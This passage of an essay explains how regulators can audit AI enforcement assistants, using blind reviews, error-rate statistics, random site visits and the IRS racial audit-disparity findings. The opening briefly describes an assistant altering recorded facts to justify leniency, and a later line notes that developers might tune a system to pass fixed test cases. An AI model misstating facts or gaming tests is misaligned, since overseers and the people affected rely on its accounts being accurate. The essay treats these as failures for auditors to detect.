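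Auditors should also specify which part of the answer ought to change. An earlier breach may affect the recommendation but not the finding. If "no label" becomes "label not clearly visible" when the owner has a clean record, the assistant is altering the facts to make leniency easier.

These pairs can reveal that an assistant is too lenient, if it stays just as mild when the drum contains cyanide, or too severe, if it ignores a prompt correction. Many of the models that refused to spend an extra cent on flour would probably ignore the correction. But paired cases only show which facts influence the assistant, not whether its usual answer is right.

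### A second opinion that doesn't see the first

Officials have to decide real cases again to check the assistant's usual answer. They should see the original evidence but not the assistant's recommendation or the first inspector's decision, because people who have seen an answer tend to find reasons for it.

Suppose the assistant recommended no action in 4,000 cases last year. The regulator picks 300 of them at random, and reviewers conclude that 15 of the recommendations were wrong. That is an error rate of 5%:

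15 ÷ 300 = 0.05

A different 300 cases would have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples. Here the interval is about 3% to 8%, so between roughly 120 and 320 of the 4,000 recommendations were probably wrong.

More reviews would narrow the range, but slowly. If the regulator reviewed 1,200 cases and again found 5% wrong, the interval would be about 4% to 6%. At 20 minutes a case, the review would take 400 hours instead of 100.

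The average also treats every mistake alike. Fourteen of the 15 errors might involve late forms and the other a leaking tank. A regulator can review a larger share of the dangerous cases, as long as it gives each one less weight when calculating the overall rate.

One reviewer's disagreement is weak evidence that the assistant was wrong, because reviewers make mistakes too. Seattle's food inspectors, for example, often disagreed about the same kitchen. Having two people review each case separately, and a third settle any differences, would be fairer and would also show how often officials agree with each other. That rate of agreement is a realistic standard for the assistant.

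The regulator should review recommended penalties in the same way. The Treasury's inspector general usefully tested leniency by rechecking penalties that IRS staff had removed with the help of software. But an agency that checks only its lenient decisions will find only cases where it was too lenient, and will probably become stricter as a result.

### Looking where the system found nothing

Inspectors have to visit some randomly chosen sites that the assistant did not flag, because reviewing files can't uncover violations that were never recorded.

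Suppose they visit 300 such sites and find no violations. If 1% of all unflagged sites were in violation, the chance of finding none in 300 visits would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the true rate is probably below 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean visits gives approximately the same upper limit.

Even 1% of a large number of sites can be a lot. The hypothetical regulator with 100,000 sites had a tool that flagged 6,800 and missed 100 violators among the other 93,200. A random sample of 300 unflagged sites would include none of those violators about 72% of the time. A clean sample of this size can rule out a major failure, but it can't show that the tool caught every violator.

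The IRS has long audited a random sample of returns, almost line by line, through its National Research Program. It samples different types of return separately, and selected about 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year in 2010–2014. These audits burden people who have done nothing to attract suspicion, but without them the IRS would mostly learn about the kinds of error it already looks for.

The agency has since begun using AI to help choose this sample too. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the IRS had not finished documenting several elements of the models. If a model favours returns that look suspicious, the results can represent all taxpayers only if the agency knows each return's chance of selection and adjusts for it. Poor documentation therefore puts at risk the data that auditors need to check every other model.

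### Unequal audits without any data on race

Comparing results across regions and groups can expose a problem that is invisible in any single case. Regions are the easiest to compare. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) describes an earlier inspector general's audit, which found that the IRS examined a disproportionately high number of claims for one tax credit in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee.

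The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) pays people with low or moderate earnings, even if they owe no income tax. Comparing EITC audits by race is much harder than comparing them by state, because the IRS doesn't collect data on race. Asking taxpayers their race might not help. Daniel Ho, who also ran the Seattle trial, said in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates had fallen sharply at some agencies that made the question voluntary.

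In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated these disparities using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and immediate neighbourhood.

For example, suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, so the starting odds that a taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88, or about 0.14. One taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, their surname is twice as common, and Black people are twice as likely as others to live in their neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds by three, two and two gives about 1.64, or a 62% probability that this taxpayer is Black.

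The calculation treats the three clues as independent, which they aren't quite. Elzayn and colleagues therefore checked its results against the self-reported race of about 2.5 million North Carolina voters and found the probabilities reasonably accurate.

They then estimated the gap in two ways. First, they counted the invented taxpayer as 62% of a Black taxpayer and 38% of a non-Black one, which blurs the two groups and understates the gap. Second, they fitted a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black. This overstates the gap, because people with a higher estimated probability face more audits even among people of the same race. The North Carolina data confirmed that the two errors are in opposite directions, so the true gap should lie between the estimates.

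The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers* reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but accounted for 43% of the audits of those claims. Software chose most of these returns without using race, so prejudice among officials is an unlikely explanation.

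### A perfect system for the wrong goal

Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random research audits to simulate other ways of choosing which EITC returns to audit. Every method in the table audits 1.45% of claimants overall. A "perfect" method chooses returns as if each audit's findings were known in advance.

| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
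| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, perfect | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most underreported tax of any kind, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most underreported tax of any kind, perfect | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A system that identified the largest overclaimed credits with perfect accuracy would still audit Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others, so testing only its accuracy would not reveal the disparity. If the goal were instead to find the most underreported tax of any kind, Black claimants would be audited at a lower rate than others.

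The two goals lead to audits of different people. The largest overclaimed credits mostly involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, an error that is more common on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest sums of underreported tax mostly come from business owners who hide so much income that they seem to qualify for the credit, and these owners are disproportionately not Black. The IRS was in effect lenient toward these owners because it concentrated on overclaimed credits.

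The existing goal had a practical reason. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370, against $23 for other EITC returns. Switching goals while keeping the same number of audits would have cost nearly ten times as much, although the extra tax found would have far exceeded the extra expense. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a companion study, examined how a similar design choice, whether to predict that a return is wrong or by how much, affects audits of people with different incomes.

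Errors in the data probably widened the gap further. Children's birth records, which the IRS uses to check who may claim a child, were more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer was Black.

IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. The 2014 system did not meet that standard. Black claimants were audited more often than others who had underreported similar amounts of tax, and a gap remained among people who had overclaimed similar amounts of credit. This evidence does not establish what a fair audit rate would be.

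The agency's measure of accuracy could hide such problems. The IRS judges its selection partly by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) notes that the IRS closes a case as a change when the taxpayer doesn't answer its letters or answers inadequately. Suppose that out of 100 audits, 40 confirm an error, 20 find nothing and 40 get no reply. The official no-change rate is 20%, but among the people who replied it is 33%. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the agency used past results to plan new audits, it could end up selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax.

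### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. That September the IRS told Senator Ron Wyden that it would substantially reduce postal audits of the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and was piloting two new ways of selecting returns. A Treasury advisory subcommittee's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) adds that the IRS stopped taking a fixed number of cases from one group of returns, because people who file late in the season differ from those who file early.

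The main IRS division handling EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, a fall of 53%. But fewer audits don't by themselves make selection more equal. If the IRS had halved its 2014 audit rates for both Black and other claimants, it would have audited 1.50% of Black claimants and 0.52% of others. The gap in percentage points would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited. Auditors should report both the gap and the ratio, because an agency that reports only one can choose whichever looks better.

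TIGTA found in May 2025 that the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. IRS staff planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers once most audits had closed, but had not decided how to use the results. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

It may struggle to keep that promise. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reports that the new administration closed the Treasury's Equity Hub, which had been working on the problem. The IRS research group that estimates taxpayers' race told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. Before-and-after comparisons will also be difficult because the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The gap could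 shrink because the agency audits fewer people, even if its selection is no fairer.

A labour or environmental regulator mostly deals with companies, which have no race. It can still compare how it treats large and small firms, or sites in rich and poor neighbourhoods. In California, such a comparison showed that water regulators acted as if pollution did more harm in wealthier counties.

### Testing again after every change

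An assistant that passes these tests may fail them later if its supplier updates the model or the regulator rewords an instruction. The regulator should keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun the full set after each change. It should hide some of the cases from developers, who may otherwise tune the assistant to pass those cases without improving how it handles others.

Comparing the total number of penalties isn't enough to audit a new version of the assistant. If it recommends penalties for 40 firms that the old version excused, and excuses 40 that the old version penalised, the total stays the same but 80 firms get different treatment. When the enforcement policy changes, officials should first rewrite the expected answers for the cases the change affects. The assistant's answers to the other cases should stay the same.

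TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) found that the IRS tested its selection models before using them but did much less afterwards. One model picks out issues on individual tax returns for examiners to review. Employees used to do this by hand, and they reached different conclusions when given the same returns. The IRS estimated that moving 14 of these employees to audit work could bring in about $26 million a year. But it had no adequate process for checking whether its deployed models outperformed the methods they replaced.

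Performance can also decline even when the software hasn't changed. A new tax law or a new kind of fraud can weaken the connection between what is on a return and whether the taxpayer owes more, a problem known as model drift. Regular random reviews of current cases can detect this, but fixed test cases won't because they describe last year's taxpayers.

### Who can do the checking

Inspectors general are well placed to run these tests because they work inside government and can see confidential files, but they can only recommend changes. The IRS agreed to monitor its selection models better, subject to staffing constraints, but a federal oversight website lists TIGTA's recommendations as open. GAO, which reports to Congress, also lists all six of its 2024 recommendations on audit selection as open, and its latest notes on the IRS's progress date from January 2025.

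National audit offices have started by auditing how agencies manage AI. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), found that the tax office was using 43 of its own AI models in May 2024. By August, 74% of its models in use had no completed data ethics assessment. According to *AI governance in government*, an article from the Australian law firm Mallesons, the ANAO will look at governance first while it develops the skills for more technical audits. Britain's NAO (2026) says informing trust in public-sector AI will be central to its role.

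It makes sense to start with governance, because an agency can't test models it can't list. In its 2026 audit of the IRS, GAO found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory didn't explain how the tool would benefit the agency, so an auditor has no stated aim to measure those tools against. Even with a completed ethics assessment, an auditor would have to review actual cases to tell whether the plating shop deserved a warning.

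Courts can compel an agency to produce evidence, and one court exposed the unlawful averaging behind Robodebt. But courts mostly hear from people an agency has treated harshly, and American courts seldom review decisions not to enforce.

A firm's workers and neighbours are the people most likely to notice misplaced leniency. In Wisconsin, an advocacy group's volunteers found manure at sites that the regulator had not followed up. Regulators can use such knowledge if they open their complaints procedure to people other than the regulated firm, as ACUS's advice allows.

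### What to publish and what to keep secret

Outsiders need some information about a system to check it, but a firm that knows exactly how the system works may be able to evade it. The IRS keeps the details of audit selection confidential for this reason. It shared them with members of Elzayn's research team on condition that they publish nothing that would help taxpayers manipulate their audit risk. TIGTA also blacked out parts of its report on the selection models.

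TXCPA's *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026), an article from a Texas accountants' society, accepts that secrecy may suit law enforcement but objects to making it a blanket rule. Karanicolas recommends that agencies lean towards openness, withholding information only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm would outweigh the public interest in knowing.

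The tax study suggests disclosing the software's goal but not the score that triggers an audit. The goal of finding overclaimed credits best explained the racial gap, and the government had already made that goal public. Knowing it somewhat helps a business owner who hides income, but much less than knowing the score would.

A regulator could therefore publish what its assistant is designed to detect, its error rates in both directions, and its comparisons across groups, while keeping the thresholds and warning signs confidential. Independent auditors would need to see the confidential material as well. The regulator can also safely announce how many unflagged sites it will visit at random each year, because firms can't avoid a random visit and can prepare for one only by complying.
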